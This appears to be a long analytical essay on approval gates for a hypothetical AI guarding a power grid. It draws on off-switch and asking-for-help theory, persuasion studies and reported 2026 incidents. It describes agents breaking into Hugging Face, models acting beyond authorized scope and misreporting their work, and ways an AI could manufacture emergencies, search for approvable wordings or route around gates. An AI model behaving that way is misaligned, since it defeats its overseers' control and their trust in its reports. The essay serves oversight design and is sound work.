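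A pre-authorization for the grid could fail in a similar way. Whoever wrote its conditions a year ago would not have known that a contractor would replace the sensors this morning. The operators could reduce this risk by setting an expiry date and by suspending the authority whenever someone works on the equipment it relies on. Under the suspension rule, the AI would not have had permission to act alone on the day of the false alarm.

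A temporary measure needs less foresight. Suppose the AI cuts off the region at once and the operator reviews the decision within ten minutes. If the operator recognizes a false alarm, power comes back after 100 units of harm instead of 600. This policy has an expected value of $600 + 100q$, which is better than acting with no review. It is also better than asking first if an answer would take longer than $1.25q$ minutes, or 75 seconds for a perfect approver.

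That result depends on how much of the harm people can undo. Restoring the power does not help a patient whose home ventilator stopped, and some measures a guardian might want, such as destroying a laboratory, cannot be done temporarily. Reviewing an action that has already happened may also be harder than reviewing a proposal. People tend to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues noted, and here the operator sees the answer already in force. The power should therefore come back automatically unless the operator decides to keep it off, so that the measure ends if the operator is inattentive. But if the attack is real, restoring the power automatically exposes the grid again.

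### Who declares the emergency?

If an AI may skip the approval gate in an emergency, and it decides for itself whether there is one, it can authorize its own actions. It could do so by honest mistake. In the waiting-time calculation, an AI that expects an attack to do 160 units of damage a minute, when the true figure is 20, will conclude that even a perfect approver must answer in under a minute.

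The Patriot shootings followed this pattern. The automatic procedure was meant for missiles, but a battery that mistook an aircraft for a missile applied it to the aircraft. The identification system should have provided an independent check, but it worked worse than any other part.

An AI can also wait to ask until there is too little time for anyone to review the request. Suppose it notices suspicious readings at 14:00 but doesn't ask to cut off the region until 14:58, when it expects serious damage by 15:00. The emergency is real by then, but the AI's delay helped to create it. If silence counts as permission, the AI can also gain approval by asking when nobody is likely to answer. Agents may do this without planning to. In the experiments by Choudhury and colleagues, agents that could not reach a reviewer often found another way to make the change.

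One remedy is to have a person, rather than the AI, decide when the exception applies, or to have it triggered by instruments that the AI cannot alter, such as separate sensors that measure the grid's frequency. A fixed trigger would respond only to attacks that its designers foresaw, but a guardian is supposed to deal with unforeseen attacks too. For those, the AI would still need an approver on duty.

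Designers can also give the AI less authority in emergencies than it ordinarily has. For example, it might be allowed to cut off one district for ten minutes but never the whole region. All its emergency cuts should count towards a single limit, because otherwise it could declare five small emergencies and black out all five districts. An impact penalty could discourage needless disruption while the AI acts without approval.

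Requiring the AI to warn early would make it harder for it to wait until there is no time to ask. For example, it could be required to alert the operator when its estimate first passes 0.3, well before it wants to cut anything off. An operator who has spent six minutes looking at the readings may need only one more to answer. The record of alerts would also let investigators compare when the AI first suspected an attack with when it asked for approval.

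Finally, each use of the exception could suspend it until a person reviews the case and restores it. This limits the damage from an AI that declares emergencies too often. It also leaves the grid less protected against a second attack soon after the first, so the review has to be quick. Counting the emergencies the AI declares can also help reviewers assess its judgement. If experience suggests one serious attack every five years and the AI has declared three emergencies since January, its judgement probably needs correcting.

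### Noticing a fast event

All these designs assume that people know something is happening. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they looked for material that might help them pass. There was no authorization gate, but the timeline shows how slowly people can recognize what fast systems are doing.

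Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes Hugging Face's disclosure, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the date Hugging Face cut off the agents.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took over an internal server that supplied software packages | OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
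| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | OpenAI found the takeover and disconnected the server |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8–9 July | Reached the public internet through the same kind of server | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
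| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

Once the agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own models. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, with help from an open-weight AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

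Nobody could have reviewed the agents' actions one at a time. Dubach counts about 17,600 of them between 9 and 13 July, an average of more than two a minute around the clock. The ten checkers in Yudkowsky's example, who together make 440 checks a day, would have needed 40 days to review them all.

But OpenAI did receive alarms. The alert of 27 June led its staff to the right test and to the server that the agents were misusing, but they judged that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Once its staff recognized the danger, they moved quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 collections of files that the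 agents were using to communicate.

Thirteen hours is much longer than the limits in the grid example. A guardian AI that had recognized the break-in when it started could have asked to disconnect the affected machines, waited an hour for a considered answer, and still acted before the agents had gone much further. The delay in this case came from recognizing the break-in, not from approving a response. Better detection and an on-duty approver who took alerts seriously would have left little need for emergency powers, though a faster attack might still require them.

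The timeline gives less support to ratification. An approver who learns of a ten-minute blackout nine days later has nothing left to decide, so the AI would have to notify the approver when it acts, and the measure would have to expire automatically. Ending a measure also takes judgement. OpenAI disconnected the compromised server on 5 July, repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests two days later, but by the next day the agents had found another way out.

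## How rarely can an agent ask and still be safe?

Every question takes some of the approver's attention and, in an emergency, some of the time left to act. An agent should therefore ask only when the answer is likely to be worth that attention and time. Researchers have worked out how much an agent gains from a single question, and how often it must ask to avoid catastrophe over a long series of decisions.

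### The value of one question

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (value zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the human always chooses correctly. Proposing the action is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average, because the human allows it when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. A robot that doesn't ask has to make the same choice in both cases, so the most it can expect is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. Asking is never worse:

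$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The two sides are equal only if the robot already knows whether the action would do good or harm.

In the grid example, the regional cut is worth 900 in a real attack and −600 in a false alarm. If the probability of an attack is 0.8 and a refused cut again counts as zero, a perfect approver adds 120 to the expected value. The gain shrinks as the AI becomes more certain of an attack, because there are fewer false alarms to stop.

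It also shrinks if the approver makes mistakes. Suppose the approver gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not the attack is real. For any probability of attack $p$ of at least 0.4, the gain from asking is

$$600(1-p) - (300p+600)\,e$$

| Probability of attack | Value of cutting at once | Gain from a perfect approver | Gain from an approver who errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which asking does harm |
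|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 360 | 324 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 120 | 78 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 825 | 30 | −14 | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 885 | 6 | −39 | 0.7% |

An approver who is right 95% of the time therefore helps an AI that is 80% sure of an attack and hinders one that is 95% sure, if the AI's confidence is justified. If the AI puts the probability at 0.95 when it is really 0.3, it will calculate that asking this approver loses 14, when asking would gain about 386. An overconfident agent that decides for itself when to ask will ask too rarely. This is a reason to base an authorization gate on the size of the action instead of the agent's doubts about it.

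An agent that is completely certain of $U$ gains nothing from asking even a perfect human, and does better to bypass one who might answer wrongly. People would sometimes want the agent to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

They also derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

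$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain from asking, compared with the better of acting at once and switching off. $\pi$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and $\dot{\pi}$ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

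Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error by assuming that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. That assumption is generous, since Anthropic's testers approved many clearly dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any belief and any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an agent less certain so that it asks more also makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Their model covers only one decision, and the human is the only source of information about $U$. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide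 for itself.

### Asking a mentor

A guardian AI makes many decisions, and a single mistake could be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent in this position. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either chooses its own action or asks a supervisor, called the mentor, and takes the action the mentor would take.

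Over $T$ steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is a product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, if none has happened before. The product shrinks quickly even when the risk at each step is small. An agent with a daily risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 69% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a year, but less than a 3% chance of avoiding it for ten.

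The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's own. Its query rate is the share of steps at which it asks. Ideally, both approach zero as the period grows longer, so the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor while needing help less and less often. This aim is stricter than the usual one in learning theory, under which an agent's total losses can keep growing as long as the average loss per step falls.

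The agent can't learn by trial and error, because one error may be fatal and it never observes the probabilities. It needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assumed that if the agent does what the mentor would do in a similar situation, rather than in the current one, the loss of safety is at most proportional to how much the two situations differ.

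Even so, their first result is discouraging. For any agent whose query rate falls to zero, there are environments where its regret approaches 1. In those environments, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the situations into many sections. Each has its own safe action, and an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent has to guess in them and is wrong about half the time. In a simple version of this environment, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

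This worst-case result shows that no method works in every environment if the agent asks only occasionally, but real environments may have more structure than the one considered here.

### When a situation is unfamiliar

The second result, from Plaut, Zhu and Russell, is that an agent can make both its regret and its query rate approach zero if it knows a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and if that set would be simple enough to learn from examples if mistakes weren't fatal. An example is the set of rules that cut off a district whenever its load passes some fixed but unknown level.

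Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it usually picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights. Occasionally it asks the mentor at a randomly chosen step, to keep the weights accurate. It also asks when the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that it is too different from every recorded situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

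The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm each mistake can do. For longer periods, the algorithm uses a stricter standard of familiarity. The number of mistakes still grows, but the harm from each shrinks faster, so the total risk falls.

In this first model, the agent only had to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the theory to an agent that must also earn rewards, and whose actions can permanently change which situations it meets later. They illustrated the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. The agent cannot tell which action leads to Heaven without help.

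Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent using the familiarity rule can bring both its average shortfall per step and its query rate towards zero. They measured the shortfall by starting the agent and the mentor in the same place, letting them act separately, and comparing their total rewards. Some earlier theories judged an agent only by how well it did from wherever it had ended up, so an agent in Hell would count as successful because every action there is equally bad.

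The rate may fall very slowly, however. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed query rate falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Query rate over a million steps | Steps before the rate falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

These figures come from an upper limit, so an agent might need fewer questions in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggested starting with a set of past examples could help a great deal. They also said the algorithm wasn't ready for practical use.

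### A mentor for a guardian

The theorems guarantee only that the agent will do almost as well as its mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argued that a dangerous application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. A guardian might need a mentor who knows how to respond to a new kind of attack.

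A mentor also gives more information than an approver, because the mentor shows the agent what to do. An operator who refuses to let the AI cut off a region hasn't told it what to do instead. The mentor also answers before the situation changes, whereas a real attack on the grid continues while the AI waits for an answer.

If the AI recognized unfamiliar emergencies, it would ask about each one, and the operator could easily answer one such question every few years. A new situation that looks like an old one is more dangerous. When the contractor replaced the grid's sensors, the faulty readings might have matched those from an earlier attack in which the operator approved a regional cut. With no information about the contractor in its data, the AI would then have judged the situation familiar and acted without asking.

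The theory rules out this mistake by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant and can perfectly measure how different two situations are. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compared the second assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

The guarantee for simple threshold rules, such as the one about a district's load, requires some randomness in the situations the agent meets. A saboteur who can fake exact sensor readings could remove that randomness. Another version of the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses every situation, but it requires a more restricted set of policies, and the full set of threshold rules doesn't qualify.

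An authorization gate could still use unfamiliarity as a second trigger. The AI would ask before any action above the impact threshold, and before a lower-impact action if the situation was unlike any in which people had approved that action. This could catch some actions whose impact the estimator had rated too low.

### Which side effects to ask about

An agent can also ask fewer questions by asking about particular side effects instead of whole actions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that knows how its surroundings work but not which changes its user would mind. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until the user gives permission to change them.

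In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and some of them also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. The building also has a third box and another door, but no route worth taking would disturb them, so the robot never asks about them. It also has no reason to ask about moving a box unless it is allowed to open the door on that route.

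If the robot can ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it has to choose which features to include. For each possible question, the method calculates the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of another question of the same length. The robot then asks the question with the smallest worst-case loss. In simulations with ten carpets, this method matched the results of an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when the robot could ask about only four carpets and all ten mattered.

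A poorly chosen question makes the robot less efficient but not less safe, because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change. However, the robot needs at least one permitted plan to start with. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case of a robot that has none and must keep asking until it finds one or proves that none exists.

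One of their examples can be adapted to the grid. Suppose the AI has two plans for containing an attack. Both interrupt a hospital's main power supply, but one also stops a railway and the other a factory. The operator has a 50% chance of allowing the hospital interruption and a 60% chance of allowing each of the others. If the AI starts with the railway because the operator is more likely to say yes, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the hospital, it needs only 1.7, because a refusal there rules out both plans.

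Working out the best question also takes time. With 14 uncertain features, an exact calculation took about 41 seconds per question. That delay matters little for a household robot, but it would use up most of the minute an inattentive approver has in the grid example. Approximate methods needed nearly the same number of questions with much less computation.

These methods suit a guardian's smaller actions best. A household robot can safely leave most of its surroundings alone, but an action that causes a regional blackout affects thousands of things at once, and the operator can't give permission for each. The robot and the user must also share a list of features that covers everything the user cares about. If the list omits a patient on a home ventilator, the AI won't ask about them.

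### Predicting the approver's answer

In a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, Paul Christiano suggested that an agent could ask much less often by predicting the answers. He started from a genie that is safe as long as it consults people, then imagined a "pseudo-genie" that consults a real person only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would say and acts as if they had said it.

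Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie would cause a catastrophe only if it made a wrong prediction or if the original genie would also have caused a catastrophe. He also made the stronger claim that a catastrophe would require an obviously and badly wrong prediction. He set aside one exception, in which the AI makes strange predictions because it suspects that it is in a simulation.

He thought that consulting people about every important decision would soon become impractical. If people needed advice from other AI systems to answer, and those systems had to consult people too, the work could multiply rapidly.

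He also expected most wrong predictions to be harmless. An agent doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user won't order their own death. Smaller errors might lead it to do something the user didn't quite want, but they wouldn't give it a hostile goal.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first claim, but he doubted that the AIs people ought to build would predict reliably at the most critical moments. He compared the problem to ten barrels that a person can see into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" for each. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The mistake is obvious to the person, but the AI had no evidence that the tenth barrel was different.

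An AI that predicts an approver's decision from past approvals can't take into account evidence that only the approver has. If the operator approved the last nine regional cuts, the AI will predict approval for the tenth, because it doesn't know what the operator knows about the contractor's sensors.

Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that accumulate. Suppose an approver would raise a vital objection in about 1 of every 100 rounds. In each round, the best prediction is that they won't object, so an AI that always makes the best prediction never acts on the objection. If it consults a real person at random in 1 round out of 20, it has only a 5% chance of asking in a round when the approver would object.

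Random consultations can show how often the predictions are wrong, but they often miss rare errors. If the AI checks 100 predictions and the approver agrees with all of them, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The algorithm in Plaut, Zhu and Russell also asks at random, but it adds questions about unfamiliar situations to limit the harm from a wrong prediction. A pseudo-genie could adopt the same rule. It would then ask about the tenth barrel if it looked different from the others, but not if all ten looked the same.

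Yudkowsky preferred an agent that limits its effects and reports the large ones, as he did in his discussion with Christiano of learned impact measures. He thought such an agent would probably be much easier to build than an AI that could judge for itself what was good in the long term. Christiano doubted that building one would be easier than predicting people.

The case for predicting the human's answer instead of asking is strongest for small, frequent actions, where there are many questions and mistakes are often reversible. Claude Code's auto mode already uses a classifier this way. For a guardian's largest actions, prediction saves very little time. If the grid AI proposes a regional blackout once every several years, predicting the operator's answer saves them only a few minutes a decade.

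## Can approval bind a system that knows more than its approver?

Asking a real person limits a very capable AI only if the person understands the proposal, the AI does not steer the answer, and the AI then does no more than the person allowed. At the grid, any of these conditions can fail even if the operator reads the whole proposal. The operator might approve cutting power to a region without realizing that two hospitals share one backup supply. The AI might describe its evidence in whatever way is most likely to win approval. Or it might get permission to cut off one region and then cut off the next one too.

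### Teaching the approver

In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed that an AI should teach people enough to judge its requests. He expected AI to outperform people at basically every job, which would pressure companies, and perhaps armies and governments, to let faster AI systems run them. People could then lose control even if the systems did roughly what their makers intended.

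Under Schulman's proposal, which he called a leash, the AI must get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a very large payment or firing someone. The person has to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "Okay", so the AI may need to explain the background and then quiz them. He thought developers could start practising now, because an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over a password also gives some protection against fraud.

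A quiz would catch approvers who hadn't read the request. But if the AI writes both the lesson and the quiz, a good score shows only that the approver has learned the AI's account. An operator could correctly answer that five sensors agree and still not know that a contractor replaced all five that morning. The grid's engineers could write better questions in advance, such as what else could produce these readings or who has worked on the equipment this week, so that the operator has to find information outside the proposal.

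Teaching the operator also takes time. Suppose that 20 minutes of it raises the share of false alarms the operator catches from 13.6% to 90%. Under the earlier assumptions about waiting, the lesson gains about 92 units, but the delay causes 320 units of damage, or 80 if the AI isolates a substation first. Even a very effective lesson is therefore barely worthwhile during an attack, and only if the AI isolates the substation first. Most of the teaching can happen beforehand. Operators can learn in a quiet month how a regional cut affects hospitals and what false alarms look like, so that during an attack the AI only has to explain the day's readings. Schulman accepted that his leash would slow things down and expected strong pressure to remove it.

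Some plans may be too complicated to teach. In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano argued that people would have no reason to take part in the decisions of a strictly superhuman AI, because they are needed only where they have abilities the AI lacks, such as understanding other people. Yudkowsky agreed about early systems but saw another reason to involve people later, which was that an AI could be superhumanly good at answering well-specified questions and still pursue goals that people wouldn't choose.

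If Yudkowsky is right, the approver of a very advanced plan mainly needs to understand its results. A person who can't follow the engineering can still say whether they would accept a week without electricity to stop an epidemic. However, they have to trust the AI's prediction that the outage would last only a week and that the plan would do no other harm.

### Proposals that people accept by mistake

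An AI that values approval will search for proposals that people accept. Yudkowsky's objection to approval-based designs was that this search could find a proposal that kills the people who approve it. The AI would correctly predict that they would say yes. The mistake would be theirs, and the AI would have found it by looking for whatever they were most likely to accept:

$$d^{*} = \arg\max_{d}\ \Pr(\text{yes} \mid d)$$

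Here $d$ is a possible proposal, including its wording, and $\arg\max$ picks the one with the highest chance of approval. Arbital lists the related unsolved problem of how an AI can explain things to its programmers without choosing whichever explanation they would rate highest.

Even a careful approver is vulnerable to an AI that searches for a version of a proposal the approver will accept. Suppose an operator wrongly accepts only 1% of bad proposals. If the AI can predict the operator's reaction to each version of a bad proposal, and the operator's mistakes on different versions are independent, the AI has an even chance of finding one that would pass among 69 versions and a 95% chance among 300. That version needn't contain a lie. It can truthfully report that five sensors agree, and be more persuasive because it leaves out the contractor's visit.

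An AI can have an incentive to win approval even if designers don't reward it for approval directly. If its objective gives it 900 for cutting off the region, and it can do so only with approval, then approval is worth 900 to it. Designers would have to separate explaining from planning, so that the planner has no influence over how its proposals are worded. They could train a separate system to explain the proposals and reward it when operators correctly predict what an action will do, whether or not they approve it.

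The planner could still choose plans that look good even when explained honestly. Christiano said an AI should never optimize its plans to avoid people's objections, and he accepted that something might go wrong if it did. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that this kind of optimization is dangerous, but Yudkowsky expected it to reappear in each new version of an approval-based design.

Arbital also describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands the material world very well but has little or no ability to model human minds. It would struggle to work out which wording would fool an operator. It would also be a poor teacher, because setting a useful quiz requires some idea of what the operator doesn't yet understand. It might still learn from experience which proposals people approve, so its designers would also have to keep records of past approvals from it.

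### Evidence on persuasion

Current AI systems are better than skilled people at changing minds through text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

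The researchers compared each group's effect with that of a neutral chat about a nonpolitical topic. AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points, depending on the study.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
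| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

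In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and AI increased it by 21.3p.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also mostly could not tell which partners had told them false things.

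These results transfer only partly to approval decisions. Most of the participants were giving opinions on public policy, where nobody could prove them wrong, and the donations were small. A grid operator has training, instruments and a reason to be careful. The operator would also know that the request came from an AI, though the researchers cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The researchers also instructed their AI to persuade, while a grid AI's designers would try to prevent it from manipulating the operator.

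But an approver would share some of the participants' disadvantages. The request would arrive as text from a system that can produce far more than anyone can check in the time available. The effects faded greatly over the following months, and the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that wouldn't help an operator who has to answer in five minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the concern that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it, but they didn't test this.

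The experiment with the restricted AI suggests limiting the length of requests and the speed of any follow-up conversation. A one-screen request would give the AI less room to overwhelm the operator with claims, but also less room to teach the operator the background. That teaching should therefore come from another source, well before the AI requests any approval.

### Independent advisers

An approver can use other AI systems to help judge a proposal. Christiano noted that when people supervise a powerful AI, their abilities include any such help. A second AI could look for reasons to refuse the cut, check each claim against sensor readings and show the operator what the proposal leaves out.

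Suppose this adviser misses 5% of the bad proposals that would fool the operator. Then only 1 bad proposal in 2,000 would get past both, compared with 1 in 100 for the operator alone. A planner that could predict the reactions of both would need about 1,400 versions for an even chance of success, up from 69. The adviser would greatly improve protection against honest mistakes, but a fast planner might produce 1,400 versions in a few minutes.

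The adviser's independence matters more than its intelligence. If both systems come from the same company and learned from the same data, the adviser may make the same mistakes as the planner and so confirm them. An adviser with its own access to the maintenance records could be much less capable than the planner and still mention the contractor. Designers should also stop the planner from testing drafts on the adviser, because otherwise it could search for a version that passes.

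The adviser also needs the right incentives. If it is rewarded for every refusal, it will object to everything, and the operator will learn to ignore it. Its designers could instead reward it for objections that later prove correct. That works for false alarms, which are common enough to learn from, but there will be few records of catastrophes.

### Enforcing the limits of an approval

Schulman wanted the AI itself to enforce his leash, so safety would depend on the AI having learned to ask for approval. The alternative is to enforce approval outside the model. At the grid, a separate program could hold the only keys to the circuit breakers and reject any command to cut off a region without a matching approval. Each approval would name the districts and an expiry time. Even if the AI were mistaken about what the operator had agreed to, the breakers wouldn't open without a matching approval.

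*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 designs that let users set permissions for AI agents. Twelve enforce permissions deterministically, by checking each action with ordinary code or asking the user, without relying on an AI's judgement. Several others use AI to judge whether an action complies, and one relies on the agent's best effort to comply. None has a proof that its enforcement software works correctly, though 11 use formal methods to define the rules.

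The survey also found that few designers had considered a hostile agent. Of the 15 designs that state what they protect against, 10 assume an agent that means well but can make mistakes or be misled by malicious text. That assumption is reasonable for an email assistant, but an approval gate for a guardian should also work if the AI is looking for a way around it.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Claude to ask before creating email drafts, but it sometimes created a draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT asked for approval before using Gmail in an ordinary chat, but in agent mode it could open Gmail through a remote browser. The researchers found no permission settings for that browser.

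An unapproved draft does little harm, but the Gmail case illustrates the main weakness of an external gate. It covers only the routes its designers thought of. A grid AI that can't open the breakers might still change the sensor readings that another program relies on, or persuade an engineer to open them by hand. A learned habit of asking for approval could cover those routes too, if the AI recognizes that each leads to the same blackout. However, it is hard to know whether the habit will last.

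### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a new model can be less likely than its predecessor to ask for approval. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorized without asking, and in some tests described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope or for telling users about its work.

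According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to slack off when a task was difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorized behaviour. This conflict is likely to recur, because an agent that has learned to keep going can treat a missing permission as one more obstacle.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the previous released version, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. An approver who depends on the AI's own reports may therefore not learn that it met an obstacle or how it got past it.

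Tests of whether a model asks for approval may also be a poor guide to whether it asks in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what one might expect if they were behaving well to pass the tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. The tests can therefore help a company choose between models, but they don't show how often a guardian would fail to ask for approval when it mattered.

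After another incident, OpenAI relied more on limits outside its models. On 20 September, a research model meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them.

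Cutting off the internet, like a gate, works before the model acts, whereas a response that takes two and a half hours would be far too slow for the grid. For a guardian, it is sensible to put an external gate on every powerful tool and to train the system to ask for approval as a backup for actions that no gate covers.

### Who should approve?

Requiring approval restricts the AI but not the people who approve its actions. Arbital describes this as a moral hazard, meaning that control of a powerful and obedient AI may tempt people to misuse it. With a sovereign, an AI that pursues its own long-range objectives, the temptation falls mainly on the people who build it, but with an AI that takes orders, the temptation lasts as long as anyone uses the system. People who can approve disconnecting a hostile data centre could also approve disconnecting a competitor's.

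A guardian's limited mandate could restrict its approvers too. Approval would be necessary for a large action but not sufficient, so the guardian would refuse to disconnect a competitor even if every approver told it to. Someone must still decide what counts as a catastrophe, and an approver who wants to misuse the system has a reason to broaden the definition. A court or another body that has no power to propose actions could settle disputes about the mandate.

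The best approver for an action knows the situation, is accountable to the people the action affects and gains nothing personally from the decision. No single person is likely to meet all three requirements. A grid operator knows the equipment but can't speak for a whole country, while a minister can claim to speak for the country but may be facing an election. It makes sense for the operator to approve a regional power cut and for a more senior and accountable group to approve anything national.

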